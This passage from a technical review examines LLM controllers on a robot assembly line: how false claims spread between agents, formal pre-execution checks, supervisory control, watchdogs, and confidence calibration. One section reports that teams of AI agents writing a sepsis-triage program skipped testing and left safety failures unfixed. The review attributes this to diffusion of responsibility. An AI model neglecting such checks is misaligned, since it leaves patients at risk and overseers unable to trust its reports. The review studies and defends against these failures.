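How far a false statement spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks with a supervisor, a false statement that started with the supervisor reached all the agents. One that started with an ordinary worker reached only 15.9% of them in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it. On the four-robot line, the line state is in the same position as the supervisor. A false entry there can reach all four controllers, so the software that writes to it needs more care than any single robot's prompt.

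Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. If k agents that already hold the false statement send messages to another agent, and each message has a chance β of passing it on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

To fit the model, the team tracked a meaningless codeword among five agents. When every agent read all the others' messages, β was about 0.37, so one source would pass the codeword on about 37% of the time and four sources about 84% of the time. A claim spreads faster when several agents repeat it, even if they all got it from the same place.

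The team also derived a test for when a small error should grow, which is when βρ > δ. Here ρ measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the error. This test is of little use on an assembly line. A one-way chain has no feedback, so ρ is zero and the formula never predicts growth. Yet in the team's own one-way chain the codeword reached 92% of the agents, so an error can do damage in a single pass down the line.

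When the team intervened at step 2, agents had produced one round of contaminated output, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. An increase is almost inevitable, because later intervention leaves more time for errors to accumulate. The assembly line has a clearer deadline for correction, which is when robot 3 presses the bearing in.

As a defence, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents. It split each message into single claims and compared them with claims it had already confirmed. It passed on claims that followed from the confirmed ones and returned those that contradicted them to the sender. At the fastest setting, it labelled uncertain claims and passed them on. The middle setting checked uncertain claims from the most influential agents against outside information, and the strictest checked all uncertain claims this way. Averaged over the tests, 89% of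 final results were free of the planted error with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages instead.

Two other defences kept the error out of 76% and 79% of final results, but mostly by making the results unusable. Only 16% and 11% of runs gave a result that was both clean and usable, compared with 93% under the strictest setting of the team's own program. When the program examined claims without blocking the bad ones, only 3.1% of results were clean, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence.

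The fastest setting took 150 seconds per usable result, compared with 92 for self-review. That is too slow for a robot that has 30 seconds per part, though a factory that records its line state in fixed fields would not need a language model to split sentences into claims.

### When errors weaken instead

Other text experiments found that a chain of models can reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three large models revised answers on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

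Part of this fall probably comes from the order of the models. The published averages match a set-up in which the worst-scoring model, GPT-5.3, always came first and the best-scoring, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, always came last. But some of the correction seems to be real, because the final score was still only 0.33 to 0.34 when the team reversed the roles and put GPT-5.3 last.

The team also traced individual claims from one model to the next. The later model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. It deleted another 11.4% and mistakenly corrected 3.8% that had been right. These losses help explain why factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% over the three-model chains while the score for unsupported claims improved.

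The difference from the planted-error study makes sense given what the later models could know. A model can check a false statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but its training doesn't cover whether housing H117 has adhesive on it. The agents in the planted-error study likewise had no independent knowledge of the planted claim, so the spread that Xie and colleagues measured is the better guide for a fact about one particular part.

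A similar problem appeared with small models in a factory setting. In *MICA*, Wen, Peng and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answer 160 questions about assembling and maintaining a set of gear parts. The system advised workers and controlled no robots. It met the success criteria on 41.7% of answers when several agents refined each answer in a fixed order, compared with 63.1% when software sent each question to a single specialist agent. Using a single agent also cut the answer time from 3.5 seconds to 0.7. The team observed that later agents in the sequence could not correct an earlier agent's error.

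Debate between agents raised the average to 51.3% but took seven seconds, and it reached only 12.5% on maintenance questions. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor results to agents repeatedly criticizing partly false premises, which added noise without removing the original mistake.

These text studies can't show how errors travel through the part itself. A housing without adhesive still has no adhesive, whatever reports robots 3 and 4 accept. But the factory can inspect the part, which the text agents mostly could not do. One reliable sensor reading before the press can end a chain of false reports that further discussion between the models would not have ended.

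### Predicting the spread from each robot's response

Before connecting four controllers, an engineer would like to know how far an error will travel. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REPA. It runs the same task twice, once normally and once with an error in the input, and scores how much each agent's input and output change between the two runs. It uses these changes to estimate how strongly each agent passes an error on, then combines the estimates in the order the agents work.

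On a chain, the fractions of the error that each model passes on are multiplied. If robot 3's model passed on 0.8 of a discrepancy and robot 4's model passed on 0.5 of what it received, then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original discrepancy would reach the end. The full method uses a table of such numbers for each agent, because one kind of error can turn into another, and adds the contributions where several paths join.

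Yu and colleagues tested Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters on text questions that required facts from several documents. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly they spread errors, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best simpler method. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. An engineer could use it to help decide which of two line layouts is more fragile, but not to estimate how many bad parts to expect.

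The method also helps to find the source of a fault. In a test with one agent deliberately disabled, REPA identified the right agent 77% of the time. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was right only 43% of the time, since an agent further along may produce very different output just because its input was bad. An engineer who finds a loose bearing on the assembly line might make the same mistake and suspect robot 3's press. About 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates, which is a modest effort for a factory.

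The comparison between shared and local errors may be the most useful result for a robot line. When the error was in an input that all agents received, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. In the worst case reported for the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%. The 122-billion-parameter model started from a higher accuracy, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points, so using a larger model does not solve the problem of a false line state.

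### The same model on every robot

Installing the same model on all four robots gives the engineers only one model to test and update, but it also makes the robots more likely to make the same errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots and are therefore less able to correct one another.

Suppose that the models for robots 2 and 3 each examine a description of the bearing seat, and each misses a dry seat 5% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same seat in

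0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of cases. If they always miss the same seats, the figure is 5%, and the second check adds nothing. Two copies of one model with similar prompts are likely to fall somewhere between, for the same reason that repeated votes from one model overlap.

The line can also stop when several robots make errors at the same time. If a software update changes the wording of a sensor event, four identical models may all misread it in the same minute. Two identical controllers that receive matching descriptions of a free zone may both enter it or both wait. Using different models would reduce some of these shared errors, but the models would still share the line state. Two checks are more independent if they use different evidence, such as a camera image and the measured flow of adhesive.

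### Checking less in a team

Even a model that can find a fault may not look for it when other agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, which are far larger than any model a factory could install beside a robot.

In one task, a single agent or a team of agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for a module. The instructions set a safety target and a cost target that no program could meet together. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. With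 Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An engineer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how well its model works alone, or from how a team did on another job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, discovered that it missed patients or tried to fix it. Across the models, a single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

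Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat was also unreliable. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

Work on a robot line is easily divided in the same way. Robot 2's prompt covers adhesive and robot 3's covers the press, but it might be that neither prompt makes any controller responsible for whether the finished joint holds. Small models with a short list of operations have less freedom to ignore a problem than programmers do, and nobody has measured whether they ignore problems in this way. An engineer could test this by running all four controllers, sending a housing with a dry seat and a false record down the line, and counting how often any controller requests a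 check before the press closes.

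## Checking the order of operations outside the model

The four-robot line has a few exact order rules. A short program can apply them the same way every time, so a factory doesn't have to rely on the language model to follow them. The model can draft a dependency graph once for each product, and ordinary scheduling software then decides what runs next. Alternatively, the model can keep proposing plans or single commands, and each one must pass a pre-execution check by separate software before a robot acts on it.

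### Drafting a graph once

A live task controller on this line makes 1,920 decisions an hour. With a dependency graph, the model produces only one output per product. The graph has five operations and four arrows, so an engineer can check it in a minute or two. The method depends on this check because the scheduler follows the graph on every housing, including any errors in it. If the arrow from adhesive to bearing is missing, for example, the scheduler may press bearings into dry seats all day.

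*IMR-LLM* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) applies this approach to factory tasks using a disjunctive graph, a standard tool in production scheduling. As in a dependency graph, arrows show which operation on a workpiece must come first. Undirected edges join pairs of operations that need the same robot or machine and so can't run at the same time. Scheduling means giving each of these edges a direction without creating a loop, because the operations in a loop would all wait for each other.

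The undirected edges can express the mutual-exclusion rule, which a plain dependency graph can't. On the invented line, an engineer could treat the shared zone as a machine that only one robot may use at a time. An undirected edge would join "press bearing into H117" and "apply adhesive to H118". If robot 3 is ready first, the scheduler points the edge from the pressing step to the adhesive step, and robot 2 waits.

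In this system, the language model lists the operations, assigns each one to a robot and sets the order of operations for each workpiece. Software adds the undirected edges and directs them on a first-come, first-served basis. Su and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 50 tasks, such as welding, polishing and assembly, in scenes that production-line designers had adapted from real factories. The hardest tasks involved up to 7 robots and 24 operations.

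For comparison, the team adapted three earlier planners, all using GPT-4o. In SMART-LLM and LaMMA-P, the model writes the order of operations directly. In LiP-LLM, it writes out all the dependencies, including those between workpieces. The results on the hardest tasks were as follows:

| Method | Scheduling efficiency | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-LLM | 0.04 | 0% |
| LaMMA-P, best version | 0.26 | 20% |
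| LiP-LLM | 0.28 | 24% |
| IMR-LLM with GPT-4o | 0.75 | 68% |
| IMR-LLM with Qwen3-32B | 0.71 | 60% |

Scheduling efficiency is 1 if the schedule is as short as the reference schedule. It is 0 if the schedule can't run, or if the model chose the wrong operations or robots. Completing a task also required the model to write working robot programs, but a task controller calls programs that already exist, so scheduling efficiency is the more relevant measure.

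The earlier planners differ from IMR-LLM in several ways, but the paper also tests versions of its own system that change only the scheduling step. When GPT-4o wrote the order directly, efficiency on the hardest tasks fell from 0.75 to 0.07 and no task succeeded. When it wrote the dependencies between all the operations, efficiency was 0.39. The model chose operations and robots about equally well in all three versions, so the loss came from the scheduling. With a single robot, all three versions scored a perfect 1.00. GPT-4o could order the steps of a simple job, but it could not reliably coordinate several robots that needed the same equipment.

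Both models in this study are too large to count as small, but *DART-LLM* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for a smaller one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. It planned work for an excavator and dump trucks, where a truck that leaves too early spoils the job. On the most complex of three levels, with 22 instructions, the model succeeded 84% of the time when it had to list the prerequisites of every step, and 45% of the time without that list. GPT-4o gained much less, from 85% to 93%. Writing the dependencies down seems to make up for some of what a small model lacks in reasoning, though 84% is still far too low to skip the engineer's check. The team also ran one soil-moving task with the small model on real machines.

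Software can easily find some of the faults in a draft task graph. In *OSDAG* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026), a large Google model drafts the graph in 9 to 14 seconds. The software rejects any graph that contains a loop, refers to a missing task or sends a robot to an object it can't reach. A scheduler then gives each robot its next task as soon as the prerequisites are finished. In simulated table-top tasks, every trial failed when the team removed the dependencies, because robots reached for the same object or acted in the wrong order.

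None of these tests would find a missing arrow. If the graph lacks the arrow from the adhesive step to the bearing step, it still has no loops, and every robot can still do its assigned job. To find this fault, the software needs a separate rule stating that the adhesive step comes before the bearing step.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about what happens and in what order. The version for finite traces applies to sequences of events that come to an end, such as the steps in making one housing. The main rules of the four-robot line need only two of its operators, "until" and "always":

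```
(not press_starts) until adhesive_done
(not screws_start) until press_done
always not (robot_2_in_zone and robot_3_in_zone)
```

Under the first rule, the press must not start until the adhesive is done, and the adhesive must be done before the sequence ends. A plan that leaves out the adhesive therefore breaks the rule, even if it never uses the press.

The two precedence rules have to apply to each housing separately. The first rule stays satisfied once adhesive has been applied, so if an engineer wrote it for the whole line, applying adhesive to the first housing of the shift would allow the press to close on every dry housing after it. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including the product, the robot and the location in the name of every event.

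Software can translate each rule into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states and a fixed response to each event. The automaton for the first rule has three states:

| Current state | Adhesive done | Press starts | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Go to "satisfied" | Go to "violated" | Stay |
| Satisfied | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Violated | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Suppose that the model proposes this sequence for housing H117, with no adhesive step:

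load housing → robot 2 enters zone → robot 2 withdraws → press starts

The automaton begins in "waiting" and stays there for the first three events. The fourth event moves it to "violated", so the software rejects the plan before any robot moves. If the plan had stopped after the third event, the automaton would have ended in "waiting", and the software would have rejected it because the adhesive was still missing.

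The same automaton can check live commands. The software stores the current state for each housing and looks up what the proposed command would do to it. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second, even with many rules, and works the same way whichever model proposed the command.

### Checking every order a plan allows

A plan for several robots is harder to check because it doesn't fix the exact order of events. Suppose a plan lets robot 2 apply adhesive to H118 and robot 3 press the bearing into H117, with no arrow between the two operations. Their starts and ends can occur in six different orders. One robot finishes before the other starts in two of these orders, but both arms are in the shared zone at once in the other four. A trial run that followed one of the two safe orders would reveal no problem.

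Lim and colleagues' software checks all the possible orders by examining the situations that can arise, rather than listing the orders one by one. In this example, each of the two operations is waiting, running or finished, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 situations. Only the one with both operations running breaks the rule.

The search begins with the plan at its start and the rule's automaton in its first state. The software works out which events could come next and, for each one, updates the state of the plan and the automaton. If the automaton reaches "violated", the search stops and reports a violation. Otherwise, the software stores the new combination of states and continues, skipping any combination it has already examined. The search is depth-first, so it follows one branch as far as it goes before returning to the others. The software then repeats the search for the next rule. A plan that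 passes obeys the rules in every order the robots could follow, whatever each robot's speed.

When a plan fails, the model receives the plan, the broken rule, a sequence of events that breaks the rule, and a list of the available robots and functions. It then proposes a repair. The team allowed up to five repairs.

### Results with GPT-5

Lim and colleagues tested the method in three assembly scenarios, with 20 trials each. GPT-5, a large OpenAI model, wrote the plans. In the comparison condition, it received the same rules in ordinary language, but no software checked the result. The scores are for the plans, not for robots carrying them out.

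| Robots / parts / rules | Rules obeyed without check | Rules obeyed with check | Average repairs | Situations examined | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 170 | 0.10 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1,378 | 1.53 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 14,618 | 25.46 s |

Without the check, even GPT-5, which is far more capable than any model a factory could install beside a robot, broke half of its rules in two of the scenarios. It had only two to four rules to follow, all of them in its prompt. Putting a rule in the prompt is evidently much less reliable than enforcing it with a check.

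The comparison isn't quite even, since the checked version had up to five more attempts at each plan. Some of the gain may come simply from trying again, though without the check nobody would know which attempt to keep.

The scores with the check are below 100% because GPT-5 sometimes failed to produce a correct plan within five repairs. The checker had found the violations, but the study still scored these plans because it measured the quality of the final plan. A strict gate would block them, so every plan that reached the robots would obey all the written rules, but the factory would sometimes have no plan to run.

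The percentages also allow an estimate of how often a strict gate would have refused a plan. In the largest scenario, 20 plans with four rules each give 80 cases, of which 69 were correct. The 11 violations must fall in at least 3 plans and at most 11, so the gate would have refused between 15% and 55% of the plans. In the smallest scenario, it would have refused two or three of the 20 plans.

Checking outside the model is attractive mainly because it protects the order of operations, as far as the rules describe it, even when the model is weak. A small model would probably need more repairs and have more plans rejected, which would take time and make the factory less flexible. But more bad plans would not get through, because the test is the same for every model.

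The checking time is a more practical concern. The number of situations grew 86-fold from the smallest scenario to the largest, while the checking time grew about 250-fold. Waiting 25 seconds for a plan is acceptable before a factory starts a new batch, but too slow for a robot that needs a decision every 7.5 seconds. Lim and colleagues plan to use more efficient search methods for larger systems. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement, since other software handles far more situations.

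### Computing the allowed moves in advance

Looking up each live command in the automata is fast, but it can still allow a deadlock. Every command that led to the earlier deadlock between robots 2 and 3 over the shared zone followed the rules. The mistake was letting robot 2 into the zone while station 3 still held an unfinished housing, and checking one command at a time would not catch this.

Supervisory control theory deals with this problem by working out the consequences beforehand. Ramadge and Wonham developed it in the 1980s, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recount. An engineer describes each machine as an automaton and adds the rules in the same form. Software then computes a supervisor, a program that observes events and blocks some of the possible next ones. (This supervisor is unrelated to the person whom `call_supervisor` alerts.)

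The theory separates events that the supervisor can block, such as a command to enter the shared zone, from those it can't, such as a sensor signal or a jam. According to *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025), the resulting supervisor is guaranteed to enforce all the rules in the model, restrict only events that it can block, and always leave the system able to reach a state that the engineer has marked as complete.

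*Supervisor Synthesis*, by Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a canal lock. The gate motor is on or off, and the water on the two sides is level or not, which gives four combinations. The motor may start only when the water is level, so the supervisor blocks "motor on" in the one combination where the motor is off and the water is uneven, and allows everything else.

For larger systems, the software works backwards from the forbidden situations. Suppose robot 3's arm always swings through the shared zone after pressing a bearing, and nothing can stop this movement once the press has started. While the press is closing, the zone is empty, so the mutual-exclusion rule alone would let robot 2 enter. The supervisor has to keep robot 2 out, because robot 3's swing, which it can't block, would then lead to a collision. The software also forbids situations from which the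 line can't finish its work, which removes the deadlock. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to exclude.

The supervisor is "most permissive", meaning that it blocks only the actions it has to. This matters because an overcautious check would leave the language model with no actions to choose from.

The difficulty is the number of state combinations. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each already have about 10 million. The four-robot line, with five conditions per station, has only 625. The production cell in Giagiakos's *Supervisory Control of a Flexible Manufacturing Unit* (2025) is of similar size. It contains a robot, three conveyors and four processing machines. Seven of these eight have two states each and the assembly machine has three, which makes 2⁷ × 3 = 384 combinations before adding the rules for buffers and product routes.

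For much larger systems, engineers need to divide the problem. Fokkink and colleagues describe a Dutch canal lock whose supervisor had 6.0 × 10²⁴ states when treated as a single block. Splitting the requirements and components into smaller groups, each with its own supervisor, and treating the stop buttons separately reduced this to 7.7 × 10⁸. The separate supervisors can block one another, so engineers then have to verify the combined system. Engineers have also generated PLC code from a supervisor for a rotating bridge in the Netherlands and used it to operate the bridge.

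### What the model still adds

A supervisor only blocks events, so something else has to choose among those that remain. On a bridge, this is usually a human operator, who decides when to stop the traffic for a ship. On a robot line, a language model could make the choice. The supervisor would list the permitted commands before each decision, and the software could limit the model's output to them.

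In normal operation, the language model would have very little to decide. The four-robot line is a chain, so each robot usually either has one sensible operation available or waits. If the supervisor permits only one operation, the model only adds delay. Robots 2 and 3 may sometimes be ready for the shared zone at the same time, but a simple priority rule can decide which enters first. The robot in the cell that Giagiakos models has more choice, with seven places to pick up a part and seven to put one down, but a scheduling program is still likely to choose faster and at least as well.

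The model is more useful when something goes wrong. If the press jams, the permitted responses might be to retry, to finish the housings already past the press or to call a person. The best one may depend on a note from the last shift or the wording of an error message, neither of which a scheduler can interpret. A supervisor can make this choice safer. For example, it could have blocked the reverse command in the Stuttgart test by enforcing a rule that no conveyor may move after a fault until a person resets it.

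However, the engineer has to include the jam in the description of the machine. If the description omits it, the supervisor's record stops matching the line when a jam occurs, and the supervisor's guarantees no longer apply. The supervisor is therefore weakest against unforeseen events, which are the main reason to run a language model live.

A supervisor also does not ensure that work gets done. It keeps completion possible, but the model may never issue the commands needed to finish. On the four-robot line, a model that outputs `wait` every time satisfies all three rules while no housing moves, so the factory needs a separate limit on waiting.

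When the product changes, the robot descriptions stay the same and only some of the rules change. A language model could draft the new rules off the line from a customer's order, with an engineer checking them. This is probably a better use of the model than choosing routine operations, as long as the rules are right.

### Rules translated wrongly

A formal check enforces the rule as written, which may differ from what the engineer meant. *Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well local models turn written requirements into mathematical constraints for a scheduling program. The test covered six kinds of requirement, such as deadlines and minimum waiting times, and the models could consult a database of standard formulas. Qwen2.5-7B formulated 28% of the constraints correctly, Llama-3-8B 32% and a 32-billion-parameter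 model 82%.

The small models' worst results are relevant to the dry joint. One requirement set a maximum time between two steps, because in aircraft manufacturing the rivets have to go in before the adhesive loses its strength. Both small models got this requirement wrong every time. The bearing on the invented line may well need a similar rule.

Training can make a small model much better at a narrow task, as it did when Choe and colleagues fine-tuned one on navigation instructions. But an error in a rule affects every plan that the software checks against it. Lim and colleagues use a language model to translate the rules and assume that an expert then confirms each one. They acknowledge that relying on an expert limits how quickly the system can adapt to change.

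A factory with a line like the invented one could avoid almost all translation, because most of the line's rules have the form "A before B" or "never C with D". An engineer could pick the operations from two menus, and ordinary software could write the formula.

When the rules are more complicated, example sequences are easier to review than formulas. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses them for farm robots. One large language model writes the robot's plan from the farmer's request, and another independently writes a temporal-logic formula. Software generates sequences that satisfy the formula, and a person or a third model judges whether they match the request. A conventional checking program then compares the plan with the formula. One request was for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings at each tree, one at each, or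 two readings between them. The example sequences exposed the wrong interpretation, and the system corrected it.

One model writes the plan and the other separately writes the rule for checking it. If one model wrote both, it could misread the request and produce a faulty plan that passed a faulty check. Separating the work reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In simulation, the system attempted each of 14 missions five times. It succeeded every time on 11 missions, four times on one and twice on each of the other two.

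### False events and missing rules

A correct automaton can still receive false information. In the blocked-nozzle example, Robot 2's false report about H117 would move the automaton from "waiting" to "satisfied", and the check would let the press close. Lim and colleagues explicitly assume that the system can observe every event that matters to the rules.

The event `adhesive_done` should therefore come from a sensor, but some events have no sensor. Wonham and colleagues explain that when a supervisor can't observe every event, there may be no single most permissive supervisor. The engineer then has to accept a stricter one, which makes the robots wait more often, or add a sensor.

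Errors in the description of a machine have a similar effect. Giagiakos treats the end of the lathe's work as a command that the supervisor can hold back, and the end of assembly as an event that it can't. If a real lathe finished by itself, the supervisor might rely on a delay that it couldn't impose. The mathematical proof would still be valid for the lathe as described, but it wouldn't apply to the real one.

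A missing rule is harder to notice. In the study by Zuzuárregui and Carpin, one of the farmers asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row. The field measured about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have driven out of it. The models' prompts included the field's dimensions, but the formal check covered only the sequence of actions. The results list a 300-foot planting mission as successful in all five attempts.

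Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that some constraints should apply to every mission. On a factory line, these might include the reach of each arm, the longest time adhesive may stand and the types of housing that fit the press. Engineers can write such rules once and keep them when the product changes. They can also add a rule after each new kind of fault, though it comes too late to prevent the first one.

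### A second language model as the checker

A formal check finds only violations of written rules. A second language model might catch other errors, much as a person notices that a tea recipe has no tea in it without needing a rule. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) tested this in *VerifyLLM* on written plans for household tasks. The checking model reads the plan through a sliding window of a few steps and decides whether to keep, move or remove each step, or to add a missing one before it.

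Five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote plans for 71 instructions and averaged 14 to 18 order errors per plan. That average overstates the problem because the scoring compares each plan with a reference position by position, so if a plan omits its first step, every later step counts as an error. The plans were still poor and needed checking, because each lacked about ten necessary actions.

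The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 hardly helped as a checker. It reduced order errors from 16.5 to 15.1 per plan, but missing actions rose from 10.3 to 11.2. With simpler prompts, it made the order worse, in one case raising order errors to 22.8. A version of Anthropic's much larger Claude reduced them to 9.5, which is still too many for any factory to run the plan.

VerifyLLM also translates each task into temporal logic, but this made little difference: without the translation, order errors with Claude rose only from 9.5 to 9.8. This is probably because no program tests the plan against the formula. The checking model only receives terms from the formula in its prompt, and may ignore them. The published formula for making tea requires only that heating the water, adding the tea and serving all happen at some point, so a plan that serves the tea before the water is hot would satisfy it.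 Temporal logic prevents order errors only if the formula states the order and ordinary software enforces it.

A second language model should not be able to approve a command that the formal check has rejected. It is more useful before production starts, when it can read the recipe and the list of rules and suggest rules that might be missing, such as a time limit for the adhesive. An engineer can then decide whether to add the suggested rule, and a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to read.

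## Detecting failure during operation and falling back

A pre-execution check can reject a command that breaks a written rule, but the robot then has no command to carry out. The check also can't detect a blocked nozzle or a model that has stopped responding. The factory therefore needs sensors and software that monitor the line as it runs, and a fallback for each kind of failure they detect. Engineers have to design the fallbacks as carefully as the checks, because a robot that stops in the wrong place can block its neighbour or drop what it is holding.

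### Late answers and unfinished operations

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback when an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. For a task controller, the timer starts when the software sends the prompt and stops when the complete reply arrives. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, ran eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a laptop. Their average answer times ranged from 0.14 to 2.55 seconds for replies about as short as a robot command. On the invented line, where each robot needs a decision every 7.5 seconds, a 3-second limit would leave 4.5 seconds for a fallback. The slowest of these models would probably exceed that limit fairly often, so engineers should base the limit on the slowest normal answers on their own hardware, not on the average.

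The watchdog should run on the PLC or another separate device, since a crash of the model's computer would otherwise disable the watchdog too. A reply that arrives after the fallback has begun can also do harm. If `enter_shared_zone` arrives four seconds late, robot 3 may already have entered the zone. The software can prevent this by numbering its requests and discarding any reply whose number doesn't match the current request.

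A prompt reply is no evidence that the robot did the work. For each operation, engineers need a measurement that would come out differently if the operation had failed:

| Operation | Weak evidence that it finished | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Load housing | The gripper opened | A sensor in the fixture detects the housing and reads its tag |
| Apply adhesive | The arm completed its path | A flow meter shows the right volume, and a camera sees an unbroken bead |
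| Press bearing | The press closed | Force and depth are both within limits |
| Drive screws | The screwdriver ran | Torque and number of turns are both within limits |

These measurements need time limits too. If the flow meter sends nothing, the software can't tell whether housing H117 has adhesive. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component in this position report an unknown or degraded status instead of passing on a guess. A status of "adhesive: unknown" should block the press, because the seat may be dry, and also block a second coat, because the seat may already have adhesive.

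Even if the software recorded every entry correctly, the line state can stop matching the physical line, for example when someone lifts a housing out by hand. Zheng and colleagues point out that reasoning can then be formally correct about a world that doesn't exist. Each station can check for this by reading a part's tag on arrival and comparing it with the expected number. The software can also count the parts on the line. If robot 1 has loaded 118 housings, robot 4 has unloaded 112 and the factory has scrapped one, five should still be there. If the sensors find only four, the software should stop loading until someone finds the missing one.

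Counting rejected commands is useful because a sudden rise often has a single cause, such as a reworded sensor event or a new model version. At a normal rejection rate of 3%, the line would have about 10 rejections in ten minutes. If rejections were independent, 20 in that time would rarely occur by chance, so that would be a reasonable point to switch the model off and investigate. However, the count misses wrong commands that break no rule.

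### Whether a small model knows when it is wrong

If the model could estimate how likely each command was to be correct, the software could accept the commands with high estimates and send the rest to a person. The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer.

Shen tested this on multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. The study measured how well confidence tracked errors using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5, and the best results among the largest models were only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509, so its confidence contained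 almost no information about which answers were wrong.

Models of every size typically stated a confidence between 80 and 100. Larger models appeared better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

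Rescaling the scores can bring them closer to the model's actual accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time when it states 95, software can replace 95 with 70. But Shen proves that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit, with 95% statistical assurance from 200 test questions. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold at a limit of 20%, and none did at 10%.

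Thresholds also failed to carry over from one task to another. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to the questions about misconceptions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A factory's threshold could similarly fail when the product changes.

A factory that runs its own model can read the probability the model assigns to each command, which remote services don't always reveal. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of question answering in English and African languages, found that such probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better, so the advantage isn't settled. Using the probabilities at least avoids the risk that the model states its confidence in an unreadable form. In *What Single-Prompt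 Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reworded prompt caused this almost every time for Mistral-7B on three of five datasets.

Neither signal can reveal a false line state, because the model can be confident and correct about a snapshot that is wrong.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist of plausible answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should consult a person. If the shortlist contains one action, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, a person chooses.

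Suppose that engineers collect 400 separate decisions for robot 2 with known correct answers, and want the correct command to be on the shortlist at least 95% of the time. For each decision, they calculate

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct command.

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (400 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, which is the 381st. If that score is 0.90, every command with a probability of at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 goes on the shortlist. When the model gives `wait` 97% and `enter_shared_zone` 3%, only `wait` is on the shortlist, so robot 2 waits without a person's input. When it gives them 85% and 12%, both are on the shortlist and a person has to decide.

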